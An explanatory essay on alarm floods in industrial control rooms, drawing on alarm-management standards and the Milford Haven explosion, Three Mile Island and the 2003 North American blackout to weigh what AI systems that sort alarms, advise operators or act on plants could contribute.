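# AI as supervisor of industrial control rooms and the alarm flood problem

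## Control rooms, alarms and alarm floods

Small crews in control rooms watch over refineries, chemical plants and power grids day and night. In a refinery, a board operator monitors and adjusts one section of the plant through screens, and talks by radio to outside operators working among the pumps and vessels. Automatic controllers make nearly all the routine adjustments, so board operators spend much of their shift watching. When a measurement strays too far from normal, the control system raises an alarm. In a serious upset, alarms can arrive faster than anyone can read them, which engineers call an alarm flood.

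Companies now sell AI systems that take over part of the operator's watching, diagnosing or acting. The term "AI monitor" here covers all of them, from systems that only sort alarms to systems that move valves. Whether it is wise to hand supervision to an AI monitor depends on how it handles new combinations of faults, how an alarm flood affects it, whether it calls a person in time, and whether that person can still do the job when called.

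### From sensor to shutdown

A drum is a closed steel vessel that receives liquid from one part of a plant and passes it on to the next. A sensor measures the level as a percentage of a fixed span. The basic control system compares that reading with a target, say 50 percent, and adjusts the outlet valve without anyone having to watch, opening it a little when the level is too high and closing it a little when the level is too low.

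Now suppose that dirt partly blocks the outlet line. The controller keeps opening the valve until it is fully open, and then it can do nothing more to lower the level. When the level passes 75 percent, a limit that engineers chose in advance, a horn sounds and a new line flashes on the board operator's alarm list. The operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, and respond, for example by cutting the feed or sending an outside operator to the drum. If that fails, the level reaches a higher limit, perhaps 90 percent, and the safety instrumented system closes the feed valve. This system has its own sensor, logic and valve, and it acts without the operator. Engineers call such an automatic protective shutdown a trip.

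The further the flows into and out of a vessel are out of balance, the less time the operator has to respond. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated a fire that killed two workers at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022. Its report quotes American Petroleum Institute guidance under which the measured span of most vessels holds 5 to 10 minutes of flow. If the outlet closes completely, a level that starts in the middle of the span reaches the top in 2½ to 5 minutes, and an alarm at 75 percent leaves the operator half that time. If the outlet still passes nine-tenths of the feed, the same alarm leaves roughly 12 to 25 minutes. Once the liquid rises above the span, the instrument cannot show how much higher it goes.

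Not every vessel has every layer of protection. BP's guidance on overfilling, which CSB reproduces, accepts several arrangements: an independent high-level alarm with enough time for the operator to respond, an automatic action by the basic control system in combination with such an alarm, a relief system designed for liquid, or a safety function that stops the feed. Of these protections, only the alarm relies on a person to act. *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015), from the consultancy exida, lists hardware, software and human behaviour as three separate ways for an alarm to fail, and safety analysts therefore credit an alarm response with only a modest reduction in risk.

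All these layers except the relief system begin with a measurement, and measurements can fail. In December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was being filled with petrol. It had a gauge for the staff and an independent high-level switch that, according to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, was meant to stop the filling automatically. The gauge failed, so its high-level alarm never sounded. The switch also failed, and the tank overflowed and burned. At BP's Texas City refinery in the same year, as exida recounts, a level instrument showed the level falling in a tower that was overfilling, and a second high-level alarm did not sound. Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have exposed the error, but the operators' display did not show this comparison adequately.

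### What counts as an alarm

Industry standards define an alarm more narrowly than everyday speech does, as a notification to the operator of an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that requires no response may be useful, but it is not an alarm. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) gives "pump stopped" and "valve closed" as examples of normal events that should stay off the alarm list. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that each alarm needs a defined response, and that its alarm limit must leave operators enough time to carry out that response before conditions get worse.

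On this definition, every alarm takes some of a person's time, which limits how many alarms one person can handle. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) estimates about ten minutes per alarm in steady operation, which covers judging the situation, acting and seeing the measurement start to return to normal.

### Why one fault sets off many

Suppose the pump that empties the drum stops. The drum's level rises and sets off its high alarm. Downstream, the flow to the next column falls, then the column's level falls, and then its temperatures drift because it is still receiving heat meant for a larger flow. These changes set off more alarms. Each alarm is accurate and has its own defined response, but only one concerns the pump.

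Several instruments may also report the same event. The drum may have two level instruments of different types, each with a high alarm and a "high-high" alarm set above it. The pump may have one alarm for low discharge pressure and another for a motor fault. So a single stopped pump can put half a dozen alarms on the list before the problem spreads further.

Alarms can also chatter, or sound repeatedly within a short time. The liquid surface in a disturbed vessel moves, so a level hovering at 75 percent may cross the alarm limit many times in a minute. Without filtering, each crossing raises a new alarm. At Toledo, one alarm sounded 22 times in a minute.

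The last cause is that engineers choose most alarm limits for a plant in normal operation. When a unit trips, its flows drop to zero and its pressures and temperatures fall, as they should, but the low-flow, low-pressure and low-temperature alarms still go off. A protective shutdown can therefore produce many new alarms just when the operator most needs to know whether the shutdown has worked. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body that CSB cites, considers flooding one of the most serious dangers an alarm system can present, and possibly the hardest to fix.

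### Standards and benchmarks

Most of the numbers come from three documents. The oldest is Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an association of plant owners. It appeared in 1999, five years after the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales that prompted much of the guidance in this field. The current fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), came out late that year. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported that it aligns the terminology with the standards and adds material on remote sites.

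The International Society of Automation (ISA) first published the American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The second edition, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), is still in force. ISA announced that the responsible committee planned to begin work on a new version in 2023, but none had appeared by mid-2026. The international counterpart, IEC 62682, is also in its second edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), whose minor technical changes follow the 2016 American text.

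The table gives the main benchmarks for one operator position, as CSB and the IChemE Safety Centre quote them. The EEMUA figures come from editions before the current one.

| Measure | Benchmark | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in steady running | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes; more than 2 is poor | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682, EEMUA 191 |
| Highest count in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
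| Count in 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 is hard to cope with; over 100 is excessive | EEMUA 191 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1 percent, over at least 30 days | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Stale alarms (on for about a day or longer) | Fewer than 5 | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Stale alarms (on for about a day or longer) | Fewer than 10 | EEMUA 191 |
| Mix of priorities | About 80 percent low, 15 medium, 5 high | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682, EEMUA 191 |

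An alarm flood is usually defined as starting when more than 10 alarms reach one operator in 10 minutes and ending when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. The starting threshold is based on how many alarms a person can handle. The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry group, estimates that nobody can analyse and react to more than about 10 in 10 minutes. That estimate is generous, since it allows one minute per alarm, while the steady-state benchmark allows ten. EEMUA expects an operator who faces more than 100 to abandon the alarm system. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites a benchmark of fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset, and adds that many hazardous sites would find this hard to meet.

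CSB calculated that a plant can meet the 1 percent target and still put a single operator through seven hours of continuous flood in a month, provided that the rest of the month is quiet, because 1 percent of 30 days is about 7.2 hours. The Toledo figures show how little warning the averages give. The console that covered the affected units spent 0.69 percent of its ten-minute periods above the threshold on the day before the fire, which was within the target, and 68.75 percent on the day of the fire. CSB therefore asked ISA to add targets for the number of floods and for each flood's duration, alarm count and peak rate. ISA agreed and supplied a timetable, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), and the recommendation was still open in May of that year.

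### The usual remedies, and where they give out

Improvement normally starts with rationalisation. A team of engineers and operators reviews each alarm and records its cause, its consequence, the required response and the time available. They remove alarms that require no response. Because a complete review is laborious, the IChemE Safety Centre allows an existing plant to begin with its "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often. To reduce chatter, engineers use a deadband, which keeps an alarm on until the measurement has moved well clear of the limit (for example, an alarm that starts at 75 percent clears only at 72), or a short delay that filters out brief crossings. During the review, the team also assigns priorities, so that colour and tone distinguish the alarms with the most serious consequences or the least time to respond.

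Other tools hide alarms from the operator, which engineers call suppression. With shelving, the operator manually hides an alarm he or she already knows about, and the system brings it back after a set time. State-based suppression uses rules to hide alarms automatically. For example, when the system detects that a compressor has shut down, it hides the alarms that are irrelevant to a stopped compressor.

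All this works rather well on an ordinary day, because much of the alarm load is then repeats and pointless messages. But operators hardly need alarms when the plant is stable. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that alarm systems are most useful during an upset, which is when most of them fail.

The Toledo record gives a rough idea of how much filtering could achieve in a flood. In the 75 minutes before the fire, the console received 765 alarms from 203 tags, a tag being the label of one measurement or device. The six most frequent alarms made up nearly half of the total, and deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable, as CSB concludes. But if perfect filtering had cut every tag to a single alarm, 203 alarms would still have come in, or about 27 every ten minutes, which is nearly three times the flood threshold.

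Priorities and shelving fail for a different reason. They depend on the operator's attention and judgement, which a flood has already used up. CSB notes that colour coding can do little for an overwhelmed operator. Shelving alarms under pressure can also cause harm. At Toledo, a board operator shelved two high-level alarms on a tower while it was filling with naphtha, a light flammable liquid.

State-based suppression looks more promising, because it needs no attention at the time. Reising and Montgomery, whose study exida cites, concluded that floods call for such dynamic methods, and they are probably right that simpler ones won't be enough. But engineers have to foresee each state. "Running" and "shut down" are easy to write into logic, but a unit with one pump lost, two controllers in manual and a neighbouring unit halfway through a trip may match no state that the engineers defined.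 Worse, it may match the wrong one, and then the rule hides an alarm that the operator needs. EEMUA's guide contains an example of a hazard study for suppression, which suggests that its editors take this risk seriously. Rare combinations of faults like the one in this unit also tend to turn upsets into accidents, though each fault may be familiar on its own.

### How much to hand over

AI monitors appeal to plant owners largely because fixed rules cover only the situations their designers thought of. The idea has been in the guidance for some time. The EEMUA guide has an appendix on intelligent fault detection that covers pattern recognition, neural networks and reasoning from models of the plant, and IEC 62682 has a clause on model-based alarming. Products differ in how much of the operator's work passes to the software, and it helps to distinguish three degrees of delegation.

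In its most limited role, the AI sorts and summarises alarms. When the drum's pump stops, it might group thirty alarms under one heading and put the pump at the top. The operator still decides what is wrong and what to do. The risk is that an alarm from a second, unrelated fault may end up hidden under the same heading.

A system that recommends actions also takes on much of the diagnosis. It might name the stopped pump as the cause and propose that the operator halve the feed to the drum. The operator can refuse, but during a flood, checking the advice may take as long as working out the answer without it. People also tend to accept a machine's advice without checking, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, which psychologists call automation bias. Systems that only sort alarms or recommend actions are advisory systems, because a person still makes every change to the plant.

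An acting system halves the feed itself. Engineers set its limits in advance, such as which valves it may move and how far. If it cannot bring the level down within those limits, it calls the board operator, which is known as an escalation. Plants have long automated start-up and shutdown sequences, and ISA issued a standard on automated procedures in 2023. Those sequences follow steps written in advance, whereas an acting AI monitor chooses its own steps as the situation develops.

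That freedom makes escalation hard to time. Every minute the system spends on its own attempts leaves the operator less time to respond. In the drum with the partly blocked outlet, an alarm at 75 percent left 12 to 25 minutes. If the AI works on the problem for ten minutes before it calls, the operator has 2 to 15 minutes to understand a situation that he or she has not been following, in a plant that the AI has meanwhile adjusted. The exida paper lists this "out-of-the-loop syndrome" among the things that undermine an operator's awareness. The steady-state benchmark allows ten minutes for a single alarm and assumes the operator was watching when it came in.

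## The Milford Haven refinery explosion of 1994

On Sunday 24 July 1994, a storm disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and about five hours later an explosion wrecked part of the plant. During the disruption, pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet was shut. Most of the readings that would have exposed the fault were probably in the control system that morning, but nobody put them together.

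### From lightning to explosion

According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which keeps a database of industrial accidents set off by natural hazards, a thunderstorm passed over the refinery between 7.20 and 9.00. Lightning cut the power for 0.4 seconds, and further dips followed. Pumps and coolers tripped repeatedly, the relief valves on the crude distillation column opened, and another lightning strike ignited the escaping vapour. Staff shut down the crude unit because of the fire. By the end of the morning, the only process unit still running was the fluidised catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

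The cracking unit lost its feed and regained it between 7.47 and 8.00, which made its flows and levels swing. Two more power interruptions, at 8.27 and 8.29, worsened the disruption. The debutaniser, one of the unit's columns, separates butane and lighter gases from a heavier liquid that leaves at the bottom through a control valve. That valve was stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, once the column was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system to the flare.

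A flare burns waste gas at the top of a tall stack, and a knock-out drum upstream catches any liquid carried with the gas. At Milford Haven, the drum received overflow from the debutaniser. The valve trouble eventually also shut down the wet gas compressor, which normally sends the unit's gas on for recovery, so a large load of vapour went to the flare as well. The drum could not be emptied fast enough. According to *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020), the refinery had years earlier replaced its automatic high-rate pump-out with a slower recycling system to save hydrocarbons and reprocessing costs. The Joint Research Centre found no recorded safety assessment of that change.

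Liquid therefore ran into the drum's outlet pipe, which was designed for gas and had been weakened by corrosion. The pipe broke at an elbow and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour. About 30 seconds later, a heater about 110 metres away ignited the cloud. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously, largely because it happened on a Sunday afternoon, when few people were working at the refinery. It also disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn themselves out, which took two and a half days. Damage and clean-up cost $77.5 million, and lost business cost another $70.5 million. About a tenth of Britain's refining capacity was out of use for four and a half months.

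A refinery crew can expect to face power dips, a sticking valve or a tripped compressor at some time. At Milford Haven all three occurred together, in a unit whose flare drum had lost much of its ability to handle the result.

### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

HSE's investigators found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If the two had shared them equally, each would have faced 125 in ten minutes, more than the 100 that EEMUA's guide later called excessive. At the steady-state allowance of ten minutes per alarm, one operator would have needed nearly 46 hours to handle them all.

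The alarm priorities gave operators little help. Marsh lists the number of alarms and their poor prioritisation among the root causes, and HSE later recommended that operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest. The screens also lacked an overview of the process. Without one, an operator has to remember the feed rate from one display while looking up a level on another.

The 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes have become the best-known fact about the accident, but the operators had lost control of the plant before then. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms over the whole five hours. A short, well-ordered list of alarms at the very end might still have persuaded someone to stop the feed, but it would have come too late to help during the hours when the fault was easier to find and the load on the flare system was lower.

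In an experiment reported in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. asked participants to pick out target alarms from a stream, and varied both the share of targets (2, 6 or 10 percent) and the interval between alarms (1, 4 or 8 seconds). The pace affected how well people detected the targets, but the share did not. Milford Haven's interval of 2.4 seconds falls between the two fastest conditions. The results suggest that removing irrelevant alarms helps if it slows the stream, and that improving the mix at the same speed achieves little. The comparison is rough, because real operators seldom have to deal with each alarm the moment it appears and can go back through the list if they have time.

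### The check that would have exposed the valve

Behind all the alarms was a simple fact: material was entering the debutaniser and not leaving it. For any vessel,

change in contents = (flow in − flow out) × time.

Engineers call this a mass balance. Suppose a column receives 100 tonnes of feed an hour, of which 30 leave at the top as vapour and 70 should leave at the bottom as liquid. (These figures are illustrative, not Milford Haven's.) The level instrument's range covers 10 tonnes of liquid, and the level starts at 50 percent. Then the bottom valve sticks shut while the screen shows it open, and the other flows don't change.

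| Minutes since the valve stuck | Fed in (tonnes) | Out at the top (tonnes) | Extra liquid in the column (tonnes) | Level if the valve were open | Level on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 50% | 85% |
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 50% | 100% |
| 12 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 50% | 100% |

After three minutes, 5 tonnes have gone in and 1.5 have come out at the top. The rise in level accounts for the other 3.5, so nothing can have left through the bottom. Because this calculation doesn't use the valve signal, it can show that the signal is false.

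It has to come early, though, because after a little more than four minutes the liquid rises above the instrument's span and the reading stays at 100 percent. An operator who then compares only the latest readings sees 100 tonnes an hour going in, 30 coming out at the top and a steady level. The operator would naturally conclude that the other 70 are leaving through the bottom, which agrees with the false signal. To avoid this mistake, the operator needs a running total that began before the level went off the scale, or another reading, such as a flow meter on the outlet or the level in the next vessel downstream, which should be falling.

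Running totals accumulate small errors. If the feed meter reads 2 percent high, the total drifts by 2 tonnes an hour, and after five hours the error equals the full span of the level instrument. But a fully closed outlet produces a discrepancy of the same size in under nine minutes, so such a meter error could hardly mask it.

A trained operator could do all of this arithmetic on a quiet day. According to the Joint Research Centre's summary, HSE's lessons include training staff to make simple volume and mass balance checks when a unit has flow or level problems, and showing balance summaries on the overview display.

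### The light at Three Mile Island

A valve indication had misled operators before, at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser, a vessel connected to the reactor's cooling system, opened as it should when the pressure rose but failed to close when the pressure fell. The President's Commission, which investigated the accident for the US government, found that the valve's indicator light showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed.

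Cooling water escaped for about two hours and twenty-two minutes before operators closed another valve downstream. During that time, readings from other instruments were inconsistent with the light. According to BTW Media, the drain pipe was hotter than normal, the radiation level in the containment building was rising, its sump was filling, and the reactor coolant pressure was falling. No display combined these readings into an estimate of how much water was left, and the operators cut back the emergency water supply to the reactor.

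At Three Mile Island, a valve that should have been shut was letting water out, while at Milford Haven a valve that should have been open was keeping liquid in. Operators in both control rooms had a specific, reassuring signal about one valve, but the evidence against it was spread across several instruments. Comparing what went in with what came out would have helped in both cases.

Adding one more indicator may not solve such problems, as the history of the light shows. The President's Commission notes that the plant installed it because the same relief valve had stuck open a year earlier. The light still showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. A sensor on the valve stem would have been better, but it would show only how far the stem had moved. Measuring what passes through the valve requires a flow sensor.

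### What HSE found, and what followed

The crew at Milford Haven could have prevented the explosion by stopping the feed, even without finding the stuck valve. HSE lists among the failures the attempts to keep the cracking unit running when it should have been shut down. Those attempts included the restarts of the wet gas compressor that Marsh describes. The decision to keep going must have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because the unit seemed to be recovering and an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and carries its own risks.

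The operators' training had not prepared them for a long upset. HSE asked for assessments of how staff perform their actual duties under high stress, and for guidance on when to begin a controlled or an emergency shutdown. Such guidance matters because it lets operators stop a plant before they have worked out what is wrong with it. Automatic protection was no substitute, because the separate controller could shut down three areas that the company had identified as critical (the main reaction system, the wet gas compressor and the power recovery train), and the debutaniser was not in any of them.

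HSE also paid for a survey of the chemical and power industries to find out how common such alarm systems were. Bransby and Jenkinson, the engineers who carried it out, described the work in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (1997). According to Human Factors 101, the full report concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread and preventable. In *Alarming performance* (1998), a later article on the results, Bransby and Jenkinson warned that a poor alarm system can cause operators to miss critical events. They found an average load of two to four alarms in ten minutes, according to *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015), which takes the figure from the survey and later guidance. That is two to four times the present benchmark for steady running.

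The first edition of EEMUA's guide drew heavily on the survey. HSE wrote a foreword for it, and by the second edition HSE was saying that its inspectors might look for evidence that a site followed the guide or something equally effective. The problems have persisted through several revisions of the guide. In an abstract EEMUA published for a 2026 presentation, human factors regulators report that during inspections they often find alarm priorities that are still inadequate and operators who misunderstand an alarm or are unsure how to respond.

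### An AI monitor in the same control room

An AI monitor that ranked and summarised alarms could have helped the two operators by grouping the low-flow and low-pressure alarms that followed the power dips, and perhaps by moving the debutaniser's level closer to the top of the list. But the control system recorded the outlet valve as open, so there was no alarm about the valve to rank. A summary written from the same data might well have listed the storm as the only cause. The storm did start the upset, but knowing that would not have helped the operators end it.

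Ranking alarms also requires some agreement about which ones matter, and operators may not agree. Atkinson had 13 qualified operators respond to the same 28 alarms on a simulator and rate each one from "action" down to "nuisance", using a questionnaire from HSE's survey. Their agreement scored 0.175 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Six operators in a second exercise scored 0.196. Time pressure does not explain the low scores, since only two to four alarms came every ten minutes. Atkinson mainly blames the questionnaire, which came with few instructions. Even so, software that learned to rank alarms from such ratings would have had little agreement to learn from.

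A monitor that checked instruments against each other would have had a much better chance. For the debutaniser, it would have needed time-stamped readings of the feed flow, the flows out at the top and bottom, the level, and some measurement from the vessel downstream, all at intervals well under a minute. It would also have needed a figure for how many tonnes each percent of level represents. The plant probably measured most of the necessary flows and levels, because the refinery ran the cracking unit from a computerised control system and HSE called for balance summaries on the displays. It is less certain that the bottom outlet had its own flow meter, or that the system stored every reading often enough for later analysis. Training a machine-learning model would have required a long archive of readings, though a live check would not.

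The quality of the readings is a greater worry. Tests after the accident showed that several of the instruments that had misled the operators needed maintenance. When a balance fails, the cause may be a stuck valve, a blocked line, a faulty level instrument or a feed meter that reads high, and with two or three bad instruments the software may identify the wrong one as faulty. The storm would have made diagnosis harder. While feed was intermittent between 7.47 and 8.00, many balances would have failed for a few minutes for harmless reasons. Once a relief valve had opened, material would also have been leaving by a route that plants often do not meter. A monitor that reported each discrepancy would have added to the alarm flood, and one that waited for the plant to settle could have missed the few minutes when the debutaniser's level was still on the scale.

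Still, the crew had hours to act. A message before nine o'clock saying that the debutaniser was filling although its outlet valve was shown as open, and asking for someone to check the valve, would have left ample time to do so. At 13.15, the same message would have been easy to miss among the 275 alarms.

An AI monitor could not have worked out other parts of the danger from flows and levels. The slower pump-out resulted from a design change made years before, and the company knew about the corrosion in the flare pipe, but the corrosion would not have appeared in the process data. Without that information, the monitor would have overestimated how much liquid the flare system could take, and might have judged there was time to keep trying.

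An AI system able to operate the plant could have cut the feed once the balance had failed for, say, ten minutes, without first finding out which instrument was wrong. Its owners would have had to permit this in advance and accept some lost production whenever a faulty meter triggered a cut. If they had instead given it the crew's goal that Sunday, it would have tried to keep the unit running.

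## The alarm software that failed before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, received no alarms for almost an hour and a half while their grid was failing. Their alarm software had stopped at 14:14 without any sign on their screens, which engineers call a silent failure. The two operators at Milford Haven had the opposite problem, because they received more alarms than anyone could read.

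By 16:13, an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and the outage cost the country between $4 billion and $10 billion. The alarm failure was one of several causes. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too close to its lines, and it had no effective plan for cutting demand in an emergency.

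### An hour and a half without alarms

FirstEnergy's energy management system collected readings from substations, compared them with limits, and raised an alarm when a voltage left its range or a line disconnected. At 14:14 only the alarm function stopped. The system still collected valid readings, which operators could call up on their displays.

When a transmission line trips, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, which heat up and sag. The timeline below follows the Task Force's account. AEP is a neighbouring utility, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw the reliability of the region's grid.

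| Time | On the grid | In the control room and on the telephone |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are already low | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:27–14:32 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | AEP calls about the trip; FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 14:41–14:54 | | The server running the alarm software fails, then its backup; automatic pages go to the computer staff |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and stays out | No alarm |
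| 15:08 | | Computer staff restart the main server; the alarm software is still frozen |
| 15:19 | | AEP calls again; the operator replies that there were no alarms and so no problem |
| 15:32–15:36 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and stays out | Two power plants report voltage spikes; MISO calls about an overload |
| 15:39 | Smaller lines near Akron begin to fail | |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line stays out | The lights flicker as the control centre switches to emergency power |
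| 15:42 | | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins | |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have stopped | |

The callers were right, but the operators treated the lack of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong. One operator suggested that the trouble was "somebody else's problem". The operators' confidence also influenced AEP, which decided after the call at 15:19 to treat its own record of the trip as a fluke, although one of its technicians had confirmed the trip at the substation.

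The operators rarely compared what they had heard. They kept separate handwritten logs, and the operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from the others. One log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the operator may have written the entry later.

By the time the operators understood that the alarm software had failed, fixing it had become too risky. The computer staff discussed a complete restart with them, but they decided against it because the grid was in a precarious state and they would have had even fewer functions until the restart finished. A complete restart early the next morning fixed the fault.

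It is less certain that earlier discovery would have prevented the blackout. After losing Harding–Chamberlin, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under industry rules to secure its grid against another loss, but Hanna–Juniper failed within that time. The Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have averted the blackout. Working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to act, but the company had no automatic scheme for doing this and could switch off few customers remotely.

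### A fault that lasted milliseconds

FirstEnergy's alarm software was part of XA/21, a GE Energy product. In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, GE manager Mike Unum explained that two processes had gained write access to the same data structure at the same time. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process reaches the data first.

A simplified example shows how this can stop a program. Suppose two programs add alarms to a shared list in which every entry records where the next one is. Each program finds the end of the list and attaches its alarm there. If the second program looks for the end while the first is still attaching its alarm, two entries can end up pointing to each other. A third program that reads the list then goes back and forth between those two entries forever.

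At FirstEnergy, the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. New readings piled up and overflowed the program's memory. The main server failed 27 minutes after the last alarm. The backup server then took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later.

GE engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault. They read roughly a million lines of code and could reproduce the crash only by slowing the program with artificial delays while feeding it alarms. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that FirstEnergy finished installing the fix by 19 November.

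Unum said that XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without showing the fault, and doubted that more testing would have found it. If a fault has not appeared in *n* hours, it probably occurs less than 3/*n* times an hour (with 95 percent confidence). For three million hours, that limit is one failure in a million hours, or one in 114 years on a single system. But more than 100 utilities used the product, and 100 systems together run for 876,000 hours a year, so the record was compatible with nearly one failure a year among them.

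Even this estimate is probably too favourable, because it treats all hours alike. The fault needed an unusual combination of events on the grid, and such combinations are more likely during a disturbance, when operators most need their alarms. Millions of hours of quiet operation are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the software is during a disturbance.

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on robust software. He and Unum could both be right, because testing covers only some of the possible timings, while a design that lets only one process write at a time rules out this kind of fault.

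FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed several times before in other ways, and one employee told investigators that he was not surprised when it failed again. Those earlier failures were reason enough for the company to install something that would detect the next one, whether or not it could have foreseen this particular bug.

### Why the silence was convincing

An operator who relies on alarms can tell failed alarm software from a quiet grid only by how long the alarms have been silent. *Conclusions and Recommendations*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, notes that scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in the 90 minutes before the operators became suspicious.

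Suppose that meant 40 alarms, or one every 2¼ minutes on average. If they arrive at random, the chance of 20 minutes without any is

e^(−20 ÷ 2.25) ≈ 1 in 7,000.

A simple timer measuring the time since the last alarm could have prompted operators to check the software at 14:34, half an hour before the Harding–Chamberlin line failed. Real alarms come in bunches and are rarer at night, so engineers would have to adjust the time limit, but the calculation requires no knowledge of the grid.

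It works less well where alarms are rare. At the benchmark of one alarm in ten minutes, 20 minutes of silence occur by chance about one time in seven. A silence as unlikely as the one in the example would have to last 89 minutes. FirstEnergy's operators took 88 minutes to notice theirs. An AI monitor that filters out most alarms makes normal silences longer, which removes one of the few clues that the monitor itself has stopped.

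GE Energy (2004) disputed accounts that blamed its software for the blackout, noting that operators still had access to accurate information. The data was indeed accurate. When AEP reported that the Star–South Canton line had locked out, a FirstEnergy operator checked the circuit breakers on the display and saw that they were open. But to find the earlier failures without alarms, operators would have had to search through many separate displays, and they had no reason to do so. While both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed in one to three seconds could take 59 seconds.

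FirstEnergy's operators also had a tool that did not depend on alarms, called contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen if the grid lost one more line or generator. They ran it by hand because the automatic version had given trouble since 1995, and nobody consulted it that afternoon. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) concludes that the analysis could have revealed the danger after the Harding–Chamberlin line failed.

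### The regional coordinator's missing picture

MISO should have provided a second view of FirstEnergy's grid. Its main tool was a state estimator, which combines measurements from many places with a model of which lines are in service, and calculates the flows and voltages that fit them best. If the model includes a line that has tripped, the measurements may not fit any solution.

The estimator failed at about 12:15. It was set to run every five minutes, and an analyst turned off the automatic runs while he looked for the problem. He corrected the model but went to lunch without turning them back on. Staff noticed and did so at 14:40, but the estimator failed again because another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had tripped at 14:02 and the model still showed it in service. An engineer identified the right line by 15:09, but MISO's operators consulted an outage schedule and told him that it was working,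 so he put it back into the model. MISO confirmed that the line was out only after 15:29, in a telephone call to PJM, the neighbouring coordinator.

The estimator produced a good solution at 15:41 and returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. The Stuart–Atlanta outage had almost no effect on FirstEnergy's grid and mattered only because it made the estimator's calculation fail.

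Meanwhile, MISO relied on a simpler program that watched selected groups of lines. The program took its list of outages from a database that companies did not have to update in real time. After Harding–Chamberlin tripped at 15:05, the program still treated the line as available, so it did not predict the overload that would follow if Hanna–Juniper also failed. NERC found that with current data the program could have predicted the overload by 15:10. MISO received a signal when Harding–Chamberlin tripped, but its display showed only that a breaker had changed position and did not indicate that a line was out.

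For anyone planning to use an AI monitor, this simpler program is at least as worrying as the failed alarm software. It was running, but some of its answers were wrong because its model of the grid was out of date.

### What health checks can catch

The most basic check on a monitoring program is a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is running. When FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the server at 15:08, the diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running, including the alarm program, which was stuck in an endless loop. Counting finished work is a better check, and would have shown that the alarm program had been receiving readings since 14:14 without producing any alarms. But an AI monitor can process every reading on time and still misjudge what it receives, for instance because the plant has changed since its training.

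Test signals check more of the system, because an artificial event entering at one end should produce an alarm on the operator's screen at the other. NERC concludes that full testing after the restart would have exposed the failure as early as 15:08. A test every five minutes would have exposed it by about 14:20. Engineers could test an AI monitor by replaying recorded faults to a copy of the system and checking its diagnosis. They can only replay faults that someone has recorded or imagined, so a good score is weak evidence that the monitor would correctly diagnose a rare combination of faults. On the live system, a monitor that hides unhelpful alarms may also hide the test alarm.

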